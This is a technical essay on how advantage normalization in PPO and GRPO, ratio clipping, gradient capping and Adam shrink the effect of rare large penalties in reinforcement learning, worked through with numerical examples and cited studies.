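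An accurate critic can prevent the reversal if it replaces the random outcome with a prediction. In the two-step version of the shortcut case, where the agent uses only the first TD error, the advantage is always −4.5 for the shortcut and +4.5 for the safe action. The gradient therefore points away from the shortcut in every batch, and dividing by a positive number does not change its direction. But the penalty still appears in the TD error of the second step. If that step is in the same batch, the penalty inflates the divisor, and the batch has almost no effect on the policy.

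### Divisors that keep the direction

If the code sets a divisor c before it collects the batch, the expected normalized gradient is the expected gradient divided by c, so its direction stays the same. For c = 707, the average is −2.25/707, or −0.0032. A larger learning rate makes up for the smaller size.

Dividing by a fixed constant shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 0.29 and nine batches in ten still push towards the shortcut. The penalty also keeps its full size relative to the ordinary rewards, with the same risk of disturbing the rest of the network.

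Li and colleagues prove that dividing every reward in a group by the same number cannot avoid this trade-off. They consider a group in which one reward grows without limit, and they subtract an estimate of the centre that does not follow the outlier. After the division, either the outlier's value still grows without limit or the differences among the other samples shrink to zero. A fixed divisor leads to the first outcome, and a batch standard deviation leads to the second.

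One proposed way to keep an extreme reward from inflating the divisor is to compress each reward's distance from the centre before dividing. This was tested on saved rewards from language-model training by distorting one reward at a time in groups of 16. With standard normalization, the divisor was about 28 times too large, and only 3.5% of the contrast among the undistorted rewards remained. With compression, the divisor was 1.9 times too large and 52% of the contrast remained. Compression is sensible when an extreme reward is a scoring error, but when the reward is a real penalty, it removes the size that the agent is supposed to learn from.

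A divisor that changes slowly works nearly as well as a fixed one. Suppose the code keeps a running average of the variance and gives each new batch a weight of 1%. Once the average has settled, a batch with one penalty raises the divisor by only about 4%, far too little to reverse the direction.

At the start of training, before the first penalty, the running standard deviation is 0.5, so each batch pushes +0.5 towards the shortcut, just as under batch normalization. On average, about nine such batches come before the first penalty. If the code divides the first penalized batch by the old standard deviation, the gradient is −48, which easily outweighs the earlier batches but is also a huge update. If the code updates the running standard deviation first, the divisor jumps to about 221 and the gradient is only −0.11. Pop-Art's policy gradient depends on the order of these two steps in the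 same way.

Another partial solution is to set a minimum for the divisor. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* uses a minimum that grows with the average return, to stop advantages from becoming very large when all returns become similar. A high enough minimum would also act as a fixed divisor for batches without a penalty. In the shortcut case, the minimum would have to be at least about 210 to make the average gradient negative. The average reward in a penalty-free batch is only 0.5, so a minimum tied to that average would normally be much too low.

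Normalizing within each batch gives the gradient the right direction if every batch contains many penalties, because the divisor then varies little between batches. In the shortcut case, the average gradient turns negative at about 5.1 expected penalties per batch, which takes about 102,000 episodes, or 50 times the original batch. With 180,000 episodes and nine expected penalties, the average gradient is about −0.003, close to the result with the fixed divisor.

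The number of penalties a batch needs grows slowly as penalties become rarer. If the penalty were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times larger, a batch would need a little over seven penalties, though collecting them would take nearly 15 million episodes. With minibatch normalization, each minibatch has to contain the required number, so enlarging the batch doesn't help if the minibatches stay at 64.

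### Experiments with and without normalization

Researchers have compared PPO with and without advantage normalization on many tasks, with mixed results. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the largest study, training more than 250,000 agents across five simulated robots. For the normalization experiment, they drew 2,000 random configurations per robot, turning minibatch advantage normalization on or off and also varying other settings, such as the learning rate and the normalization of critic targets.

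Advantage normalization made little difference. Normalizing the critic's targets mattered much more. It was crucial on two of the robots and clearly hurt performance on another. Advantage normalization may have had little effect because most batches in such tasks have a similar spread of advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation is then almost the same as dividing by a constant, which changes little apart from the step size.

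In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) list nine things that the official PPO code adds to the published algorithm, but advantage normalization is not among them. They tested four of the nine in every combination on two simulated robots. Reward scaling, one of the four, divides rewards by a running standard deviation and had a significant effect on the results. This supports using a slowly changing scale for ordinary robot tasks, but it does not show what happens when the divisor is computed from each batch. Their standard PPO settings also clipped rewards at ±10, so a huge penalty would have lost most of its size before the code computed any advantage.

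*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that the usual minibatch normalization was harmful when training agents to find their way to a given point. It considers two possible explanations. Early advantages may be so small that dividing by their standard deviation causes spikes in the gradient. Minibatch statistics may also become unreliable later, when advantages vary more. With a simple network and limited computing time, agents trained with a modified normalization scored 40.1, against 32.8 with none. When the number of samples was limited instead, the two scored about the same. With a larger network, the choice made no statistically significant difference.

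Results from language models trained with PPO are also mixed. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) compared training with and without normalization over four random seeds. Normalization raised the score from 0.77 to 0.89 on a task built from IMDB film reviews but lowered the score slightly on a summarization task, from 6.06 to 5.94. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved results on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. With normalization, the advantages kept growing during training even though the policy had little left to learn.

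Most of this work is about divisors that are too small. *Part I* (2025) traces unstable training to batches in which nearly all rewards are the same, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) got better results by subtracting the mean reward of a group of answers without dividing by the standard deviation. A rare large penalty causes the opposite problem by suddenly making the divisor too large, and leaving out the division solves both problems.

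None of these experiments was designed to test a rare large penalty, and their tasks are poorly suited to doing so. The simulated robots mostly earn reward for moving forward, and a fall typically ends the episode without a huge negative reward. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, plotted reward against action in several of these tasks and found that the reward mostly changes smoothly. They argue that this smoothness helps hide failures of PPO, which they reliably produced in small problems built for the purpose.

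The way researchers score agents would also make such a failure hard to see. Andrychowicz and colleagues evaluated each policy on 100 episodes at a time and reported the median over three training runs. If an agent took the shortcut in every episode, only about one evaluation in a hundred would include a penalty. In the other 99, the agent would score a perfect +1 per episode.

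## Normalizing within a group of answers in language-model training

PPO normalizes advantages over a batch that can mix many situations, while GRPO, its critic-free variant, normalizes over the answers to a single prompt. A group often has only eight or sixteen answers, so the square-root bound is low. In a group of eight, no advantage can be larger than √7, or about 2.65.

For each prompt, the model writes G answers, and an automatic checker or a learned reward model gives each one a reward. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages the way PPO normalizes a batch, by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. μ replaces the critic's estimate of how well the model usually does on the prompt. Unlike a critic's estimate, μ contains no information from earlier batches, so a penalty affects the policy only through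 the group in which it occurs.

### One failure among eight

Suppose seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns M less. The mean is then M/8 below the seven, and the standard deviation is M√7/8. M cancels from both advantages:

failed answer: −(7M/8) / (M√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

each other answer: (M/8) / (M√7/8) = 1/√7 ≈ +0.38

A failure penalized by 1 point therefore produces the same update as one penalized by 1,000. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G and gives advantages of −2.47 and +0.35.

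The length of a failed answer can matter more than the size of its penalty. GRPO normally averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so each token in a 2,000-token failure counts a tenth as much as a token in a 200-token failure. *Part I* notes that long wrong answers can therefore receive too little penalty.

If one answer in 10,000 fails, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a failure. In the other groups, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. These groups waste computation but don't push the policy in the wrong direction.

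That changes when risky answers also earn slightly more than safe ones. In the shortcut case, suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and takes the shortcut in half of its answers on average. About one group in 2,500 contains a penalty, and the gradient in those groups averages −0.17. It averages +0.46 in groups without a penalty and about +0.46 overall, which moves the model towards the shortcut. The effective penalty is about 1.4, hardly more than if a wrapper had kept only the sign of each reward.

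Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its average gradient in the shortcut case is −1.97, which is 7/8 of the true gradient of −2.25. The direction is right, but the estimate keeps all the noise caused by the full-size penalty.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect when answers are graded only as pass or fail. All failures receive the same penalty, so the division has no differences in penalty size to remove, and it gives rare failures more weight than subtracting the mean alone would.

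Let a pass earn 1 and a failure 0, and let k of the G answers fail. The standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

If k of the G answers in a group fail, each failure has an advantage of −√((G − k)/k) with division by the group's standard deviation and −(G − k)/G without it. For one failure in eight answers, these are −2.65 and −0.875.

That comparison overstates the benefit because the division also enlarges nearly all other advantages. When four of the eight answers fail, each failure has an advantage of −1 with the division and −0.5 without it. The division triples the weight of a lone failure but also doubles the weight of each failure in an evenly split group, so the lone failure's weight grows by a factor of only about 1.5 relative to theirs.

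Adding up the advantages gives the size of the whole update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the GRPO update for a prompt is exactly

σ × (average direction for passes − average direction for failures)

where an answer's direction is the gradient of its log-probability. Dr. GRPO has σ² in place of σ. A third method, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), discards groups in which σ is zero and samples replacements.

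To see how the update depends on the failure rate p, take a model with a single parameter that sets the odds of passing. The difference between the two directions is then always 1. Averaging over the possible values of k, with groups of eight, gives these results:

| Failure rate p | Groups with both outcomes | Average update, mean only (Dr. GRPO) | Average update, with division (GRPO) | Average per retained group (DAPO) |
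|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 0.079 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 0.0087 | 0.026 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.000087 | 0.00026 | 0.33 |

For very large groups, the average update approaches √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it. Bay and Yearick explain that GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √s, where s is the success rate, while Dr. GRPO maximizes s itself. Relative to Dr. GRPO, the division multiplies a prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a failure rate of one half and 100 at 1 in 10,000. The multiplier would therefore be fifty times as large for the rare failure as for the common one.

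A group of eight provides almost none of that boost. When failures are much rarer than one per group, nearly every group that contains a failure contains exactly one, and the averages become

with division: p√(G − 1)

without division: p(G − 1)/G

Both are proportional to p. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the square-root formula gives an update of 0.01, about 38 times the actual 0.00026. The relative boost over an evenly split prompt is about 1.4, instead of the 50 that the formula gives. By Bay and Yearick's approximate rule, a group would need about 12,500 answers to come within 10% of the large-group update at this failure rate. They note that the rule underestimates the required group size for very rare outcomes.

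DAPO's last column looks much better because each retained group gives an update of at least 0.33, however rare failures are. Sampling the same prompt until a failure appeared would take about 10,000 answers per retained group. If the trainer instead replaced each group that had no failure with one from another prompt, the rare failure would get no more weight relative to the other prompts, because their groups would fill the empty places in the batch.

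Silent groups are also common in ordinary training. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, which lists Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 math problems. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be silent, as would 17% of groups of 64. The share tends to grow as a model improves. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 40% of prompts still produced mixed results late in training. One remedy is to deliberately add failures, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Save Your Saturated Data* for problems that the model already solved every time.

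Bay and Yearick also simulated 6,000 prompts with one parameter each, starting from success rates drawn from Big-Math. With groups of eight, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time received 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. In the large-group limit, the figures would be 24.7% and 13.9%. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts, where successes were initially rare, had risen to 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. The formula treats rare successes and rare failures symmetrically, but the simulation gives no separate result for rare failures. It also probably includes no failure rates near 1 in 10,000, because the starting rates were estimated from 64 attempts, too few to measure a rate that low.

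### Too little penalty on easy prompts

When a group of answers contains a rare failure, the failure rate in the group is higher than the true rate. One failure in a group of eight gives an estimate of 12.5%, even if the true rate is 0.01%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the true failure rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, failures receive too small a penalty in every group that contains both failures and successes.

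Subtracting only the group mean produces a modest error. A failure at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 should have an advantage of −0.9999 but gets −0.875. The error is much larger after dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives −2.65, whereas dividing by the true standard deviation of 0.01 would give about −100. Yang and colleagues prove a matching result for correct answers, whose advantages also remain wrong after the division.

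The bias named in the paper's title applies only to mixed groups. When silent groups are included, the mean-centred advantage is correct on average. This bias doesn't explain why GRPO moves towards the shortcut, because Dr. GRPO has the same bias and moves away from it.

To compensate, Yang and colleagues track the model's recent accuracy across batches and compare each group with it. If a group did better than the recent average, they increase the weight of its failures and reduce the weight of its passes. The adjustment is the exponential of the difference in accuracy. For a group with seven passes in eight answers and a recent average of 50%, it multiplies the weight of failures by e^0.375, or about 1.45, apart from a constant that applies to every answer. The factor can't exceed e, about 2.7, so it can't bring −2.65 close to −100.

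Yang and colleagues' training results are better evidence about hard prompts than about rare failures. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their method raised GRPO's average over five math benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 and its average over two programming benchmarks from 64.2 to 66.8. With a fixed reference accuracy of 0.5 instead of the recent average, the math score was still 47.8. On one math benchmark split by difficulty, the method gained 3.4% on the hardest problems and made little difference on the easy and intermediate ones.

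### Adding a safety penalty to a quality score

Many training runs reward more than one thing. A designer might give each answer a quality score, subtract a large penalty if the answer is unsafe, and normalize the total. A rare penalty then also affects what the model learns about quality.

Suppose eight answers have quality scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, and the answer with the highest score is unsafe. The table gives the advantages after GRPO normalizes the totals.

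| Penalty size M | Unsafe answer (quality 0.8) | Best safe answer (0.7) | Worst safe answer (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +1.53 | +1.09 | −1.53 |
| 1 | −1.93 | +1.38 | −0.83 |
| 10 | −2.64 | +0.47 | +0.28 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.379 | +0.377 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the unsafe answer's normalized advantage, but it removes almost all of the remaining difference between the advantages of good and bad safe answers. Training then encourages the worst safe answer nearly as strongly as the best one.

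In groups where the penalty doesn't occur, the risky answer gets the full +1.53 for its quality. Suppose only this answer can trigger the penalty of 1,000, and each group contains it once. Its average true reward is lower than that of the other seven answers if the penalty occurs more than 1 time in 2,500. After normalization, its average advantage stays positive until the penalty occurs about 37% of the time. Between these two rates, GRPO trains the model to give the risky answer more often.

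Normalizing the quality score and the penalty separately, then adding the results, avoids part of this problem. In the group with the unsafe answer, the normalized penalty is −2.65 for that answer and +0.38 for each of the others, whatever the value of M. Adding the normalized quality scores gives −1.12 for the unsafe answer, +1.47 for the best safe one and −1.15 for the worst safe one. This fully preserves the differences in quality among the safe answers, but the model now learns to avoid the worst of them slightly more strongly than the unsafe answer.

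The designer can correct that by multiplying the normalized penalty by a weight before adding it. A weight of 10 gives the unsafe answer −24.9. The weight is applied after normalization, so it has the effect that M was supposed to have. If the penalty probability is 1 in 10,000, the weight must exceed about 5,800 to make the risky answer's average advantage negative. A weight that large also restores the noise of a full-size penalty.

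### A divisor from outside the group

Another option is to keep the group's mean but take the standard deviation from a larger set of answers. *Part I* tested this on two Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight answers each, and the training sets contained 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard math problems. On six math benchmarks, using the whole batch's standard deviation worked better than using each group's. *Part I* attributes this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive policy updates. It shows the comparison as training curves without final scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

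A batch-wide divisor preserves differences between penalties in the same batch. If one prompt has a failure penalized by 10 and another has one penalized by 1,000, GRPO gives both failures an advantage of about −2.65, while the batch-wide divisor makes the second advantage about a hundred times larger than the first. But among 1,024 answers, a single penalty's advantage can't go much beyond −28, however large the penalty is. A huge penalty also shrinks the differences within the other 127 groups towards zero, whereas with GRPO's divisor it would affect only its own group.

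*Part I* also found that computing both the mean and the standard deviation over the batch often failed with rewards of 0 and 1 but worked with rewards of −1 and 1. Normalization gives the same advantages on either scale, so the difference must come from something else in the training setup or from variation between runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger rewards still have a larger effect after normalization.

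Dividing by a long-run history preserves more. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep a running mean and standard deviation for each type of user and normalize new rewards with those. They show how the resulting advantage relates to GRPO's:

new advantage = (σ_group / σ_history) × GRPO advantage + (μ_group − μ_history) / σ_history

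The ratio of standard deviations restores the size that GRPO removed. In the shortcut case, a penalty of 100,000 gives its group a standard deviation of about 33,000, while the long-run standard deviation is 707. The first term is then about −124 and the second about −18. Their sum is about −141, which is the penalty divided by the long-run standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues designed this method for personalization, so that users with unusual tastes would not lose influence. When choosing a user's next film from four candidates, a model trained with it was right 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% for one trained with GRPO. Their experiments did not include rare large penalties. As in PPO, the running statistics would need time to settle.

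This table compares the divisors on the shortcut case, with groups of eight.

| Baseline and divisor | Average gradient | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division (Dr. GRPO) | −1.97 | 100,000 |
| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | +0.46 | 1.4 |
| Group mean, standard deviation of 1,024 answers | +0.42 | 17 |
| Long-run mean and standard deviation, once settled | −0.0032 | 100,000 |

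### Methods that resist outliers

Some methods reduce the influence of extreme rewards on purpose. In RoVR-GSPO, Li and colleagues modify GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the new and old probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. They replace the group mean with a robust reference. To find it, they split the rewards into blocks, estimate a centre for each block in a way that limits the pull of extreme values, and combine the centres. They then compress each reward's distance u from the reference:

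χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

Small distances hardly change, and no compressed distance can exceed κ in size. Li and colleagues set κ to 1 in their tests, so a reward 10 below the reference becomes −0.995 and one 1,000 below becomes −0.9999995. Finally, they divide each compressed distance by the root mean square of the compressed distances.

The test on saved rewards in the previous section was a test of this method. It used 5,000 groups scored by a learned reward model, with one reward in each group shifted by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all saved rewards. The median results for shifts of 4 and 16 standard deviations show how little the size of the shift matters after compression:

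| Shift (standard deviations) | Method | Growth of the divisor | Contrast kept among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Standard normalization | 6.9 times | 14.5% |
| 4 | Compressed distances | 1.88 times | 52.9% |
| 16 | Standard normalization | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
| 16 | Compressed distances | 1.91 times | 52.0% |

Without compression, the robust reference did no better than standard normalization, because the extreme reward still inflated the divisor.

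In training, the complete RoVR-GSPO method raised the average score on five math benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base by 2.08 percentage points with a rule-based checker and by 3.97 points with a learned reward model. These comparisons used matched settings, and each result averages three runs. But RoVR-GSPO also limits the influence of individual tokens when it compares the new policy with the old one. With the learned reward model, the reward part alone gained 1.00 point and the token part alone gained 2.20, so resistance to extreme rewards explains only some of the improvement. The rule-based checker gives bounded rewards, so it can't produce an extreme score.

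Compression suits the isolated scoring errors that Li and colleagues have in mind, but it treats a real catastrophe the same way, because the calculation's only input is a number. To distinguish the two, a trainer needs other information, such as a separate check that confirms the failure. The trainer could then add the confirmed penalty after the robust step, with its own weight.

Ranking the answers removes even more information. Niu and colleagues propose replacing the scores for open-ended writing with evenly spaced values, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, because learned reward models can produce scores over a wide and unstable range. In a group of eight, standard normalization then always gives the worst answer an advantage of −1.53, so a catastrophic answer gets the same advantage as the weakest of eight good essays.

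For tasks with an automatic checker, Niu and colleagues add a small bonus for rank to the pass-or-fail score. This keeps failed answers distinct from low-ranked correct ones, but every failure still starts from a score of 0.

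## Limits on a single update: ratio clipping, gradient clipping and Adam

Advantage normalization reduces a penalty in a batch of 2,048 to at most 45. Ratio clipping in PPO's objective, gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer then limit how far one batch can move the policy. These limits can discard the size of a penalty even without normalization, so the calculations here use unnormalized advantages unless stated otherwise.

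### PPO's objective in four cases

Let ρ be an action's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch. For each sample, Schulman and colleagues maximize

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and the clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. They suggest ε = 0.2. When the clipped term is the smaller of the two, it no longer depends on the policy and its gradient is zero. Li and colleagues write out the derivative for each combination of advantage and ratio. With ε = 0.2 the cases are:

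| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1.2 | ρA × gradient of log-probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | ρA × gradient of log-probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |

A penalty falls in the last two rows. If the shortcut's probability was 50% when the agent collected the batch, the penalized sample stops contributing once that probability drops below 40%. A larger M increases the sample's gradient before that point, but the threshold is 40% whether M is 1,000 or 10 million. The ordinary +1 has an equal limit in the other direction, so its sample stops contributing once the probability rises above 60%.

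In the third row, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the agent took the shortcut 10% of the time when it collected the data and takes it 50% of the time now. The ratio is 5, so the penalty is multiplied by 5. This is the right weight on average, because the current policy would run into the penalty five times as often, but the penalty was already enormous.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training agents for the video game Honor of Kings. Their system ran on 600,000 processor cores, and much of its data came from policies that differed considerably from the one being trained. A negative advantage with a huge ratio could then throw the policy far off course. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a floor when the advantage is negative:

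max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), cA )

with a constant c above 1. Once ρ exceeds c, the floor takes over and the gradient is zero. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses the same rule to train web-browsing agents with GRPO, because a single token that was improbable when the model wrote it can otherwise make the objective arbitrarily negative.

A drawback of dual clipping is that it drops real penalties when the policy has moved furthest towards the penalized action. With c = 3, the penalized shortcut in the example above contributes nothing to the gradient, although the policy has become five times as likely to take it.

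### The clip can't stop a step that overshoots

Ratio clipping uses the ratio from before a gradient step, so it does not limit how far that step moves the ratio. On the first step every ratio is exactly 1, so the penalty acts at full weight. For example, in a batch with one penalty, a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ from 0 to −2.42. This lowers the shortcut's probability from 50% to 8%, a ratio of 0.16. With a penalty of 1 million, the same step would move θ to about −24.

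In the later steps on that batch, the penalized sample has no gradient because its probability ratio is below 0.8, and the safe actions have none because their probabilities have risen by more than 20%. Only the ordinary shortcut samples still have a gradient, and it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Nine more passes of one step each bring the shortcut's probability back up to about 12%.

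In a neural network, an update on one sample also changes the ratios of other samples, because they share parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that ratios above 4 occur in practice, and proves that the rest of the objective can push a ratio that is already outside the clipping band even further out. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) examines repeated passes over a batch and similarly concludes that clipping does not reliably keep the new policy close to the old one.

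Ratio clipping is still useful. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. The average was negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where the unclipped agent scored far below a random policy. The best alternative to clipping, which penalized a measure of the distance between the old and new policies, averaged 0.74.

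### A tug-of-war at 20% per batch

Suppose that each batch uses its full allowance. A batch without a penalty multiplies the shortcut's probability by 1.2, and a batch with one multiplies it by 0.8. If a fraction f of batches contain a penalty, the probability holds steady in the long run when

f × ln 0.8 + (1 − f) × ln 1.2 = 0

f = 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.223) ≈ 0.45

Penalties therefore have to appear in about 45% of batches to hold the shortcut's probability down, regardless of M. In the shortcut case, they appear in 9.7% of batches when the agent takes the shortcut half the time, and would appear in only 18.5% if it took the shortcut in every episode. To reach 45%, a batch would need about 6,000 shortcuts, or 12,000 episodes if the agent takes the shortcut in half of them.

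The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each batch stops at the edge of the band, without overshooting. A full-size penalty and a large learning rate can break this assumption, as the step to 8% did.
- The penalty outweighs the ordinary shortcuts in its own batch. At full size it does, but after normalization the penalized batch has a gradient of only −0.011 and would use almost none of its allowance.
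- Clean batches have enough gradient steps, and a high enough learning rate, to raise the probability by the full 20%.
- The shortcut's probability is below about 0.83, since it can't rise by 20% from any higher level. An agent that takes the shortcut nearly always would drop to about 80% after a penalty and climb back within a few clean batches.

Many language-model pipelines use a wider upper limit. For example, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied GRPO training with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. With those limits, the required share of batches is 53%. An upper limit of 1.25 would make it exactly 50%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

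The limits are also proportional to an action's old probability. *BandPO* (2026) argues that this holds back rare but good actions, because their probability can hardly rise before the clip stops it. The same rule limits how far a penalty can lower an action's probability. One batch can take ten percentage points off a probability of 50%, but only a fifth of a point off a probability of 1%.

### Capping the length of the gradient

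The official PPO code then shrinks any gradient longer than 0.5 to that length. In the shortcut case a clean batch has a gradient of +0.25, which the cap leaves alone. A batch with one penalty goes from −24.2 to −0.5. The average over all batches is then

0.903 × 0.25 − 0.097 × 0.5 ≈ +0.18

and the policy moves towards the shortcut. The effective penalty is about 2,900, well short of the break-even point of 9,999. Any M above about 3,000 gives the same −0.5, so raising M doesn't help. Raising the cap does, and the average turns negative once the cap exceeds about 2.3.

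The cap scales the whole batch's gradient, so it also shrinks the contribution of the other 2,047 episodes. In a network with many states, one disaster could make the agent lose most of a batch's progress on unrelated behavior.

The policy and the critic share one cap on the gradient norm, which can further weaken the penalty's effect on the policy. Suppose the code normalizes advantages and the critic is a single number trained on half its squared error. The penalized batch then has a policy gradient of −0.011 and a critic gradient of about −49, since normalization doesn't change the critic's target. Capping the total norm at 0.5 multiplies both gradients by about 0.01, which reduces the policy gradient to about −0.0001.

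### Adam's response to a spike

Adam, the optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. The default settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

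Consider one gradient of size S in a long run of zeros. After k further steps, the averages are

m = (1 − β₁) β₁ᵏ S

v = (1 − β₂) β₂ᵏ S²

Dividing m by √v cancels S, so the step, in units of the learning rate, is

(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) × (β₁/√β₂)ᵏ = 3.16 × 0.9005ᵏ

The initial factor of 3.16 is the limit that *Adam* (2014) gives for a parameter whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step. The steps form a geometric series, so the total movement is

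3.16 / (1 − 0.9005) ≈ 32 learning rates

whatever the size of the penalty. The same series appears in a bound for sparse gradients in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). At a learning rate of 0.0003, 32 learning rates is about 0.01, enough to take the shortcut's probability from 50% to 49.8%. In a large network many parameters move at once, so the change in behavior can be much bigger.

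The total depends on the settings. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that language-model training often uses β₂ = 0.95. At that value, an isolated spike moves a parameter by a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) shows that the response to a spike of any size stays bounded if β₂ > β₁². Both settings easily satisfy this condition. If the condition fails, √v shrinks faster than m after the spike, and the later steps can grow with M.

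Patitucci and Mokhtari object that Adam spreads a spike over many steps, and they propose dividing each gradient by its scale before averaging. For an isolated spike at default settings, this change would make little difference. Their method moves the parameter by about 35 times the learning rate, and LaProp, an older optimizer with the same order of operations, moves it by 31.6 times.

### Smaller steps after the spike

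M does affect later updates, because in practice the gradients between penalties are not zero and the spike stays in v for a long time. Suppose a parameter has had thousands of gradients of +0.25, so that each update moves it by one learning rate, and then receives a spike about 100 times as large. Once the spike has left m, ordinary updates are only about 0.3 learning rates each. Their size takes more than 2,000 updates to get most of the way back to normal, and each further tenfold increase in M adds about 4,600.

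These smaller steps partly restore the penalty's weight, because they also slow the drift back towards the shortcut. If the spike is R times the ordinary gradient, the early ordinary steps have size 31.6/R and grow by a factor of e every 2,000 updates as v decays. Adding them up until they cancel the 32 learning rates of movement gives

updates needed to undo the spike ≈ 2,000 × ln(1 + R/2,000)

For R = 100 the result is about 98 updates, so the penalty keeps almost its full weight relative to ordinary gradients. For R = 1,000 it is about 810 updates. Adam compresses larger penalties heavily, to 3,600 updates for R = 10,000 and 7,900 for R = 100,000.

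Learning then slows, because any parameter that responded to the penalty takes small steps on everything else it influences. *Adafactor* (2018) describes the general problem that, with β₂ = 0.999, the estimate of a gradient's size is out of date, which makes some updates larger than intended and others smaller.

The derivation assumes isolated penalties, but in the shortcut case at even odds, one batch in ten contains a penalty. With one gradient step per batch, v averages over about a hundred penalties and settles near 66, so a new penalty raises it by only about 1%. Adam then acts like division by a constant, and the average step is −2.25/√66, or −0.28 learning rates, which correctly points away from the shortcut.

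### Why the order matters

PPO code caps the gradient before passing it to Adam. If every other gradient were zero, the cap would change nothing, since *Adam* shows that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the update the same. A spike of 0.5 in a run of zeros still moves the parameter by a total of 32 times the learning rate. The cap weakens the penalty by shrinking its gradient relative to the ordinary ones. It reduces a penalized batch's gradient from about 97 times the size of a clean batch's to twice the size, so two clean batches can undo the penalized one.

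The alternative is to cap the step that comes out of Adam. *Adafactor* does something similar. It shrinks an update whose typical size exceeds a threshold, on the grounds that capping the gradient doesn't guarantee a small update in adaptive methods. The table compares capping before and after Adam on the shortcut case, with θ held at 0 and one gradient step per batch.

| Procedure | Gradient that enters Adam from a penalized batch | Average step (learning rates) |
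|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | −24.2 | −0.28 |
| Gradient capped at 0.5, then Adam | −0.5 | +0.62 |
| Adam, then step capped at 1 learning rate | −24.2 | −0.28 |

The cap on the step almost never acts here, because a single penalty moves θ by only about 0.3 learning rates in one step. For an isolated spike in a run of zeros, the cap would act on the first 11 steps and reduce the total movement from 32 learning rates to 21. Capping the step limits the danger of a single huge update while keeping most of the penalty's effect.

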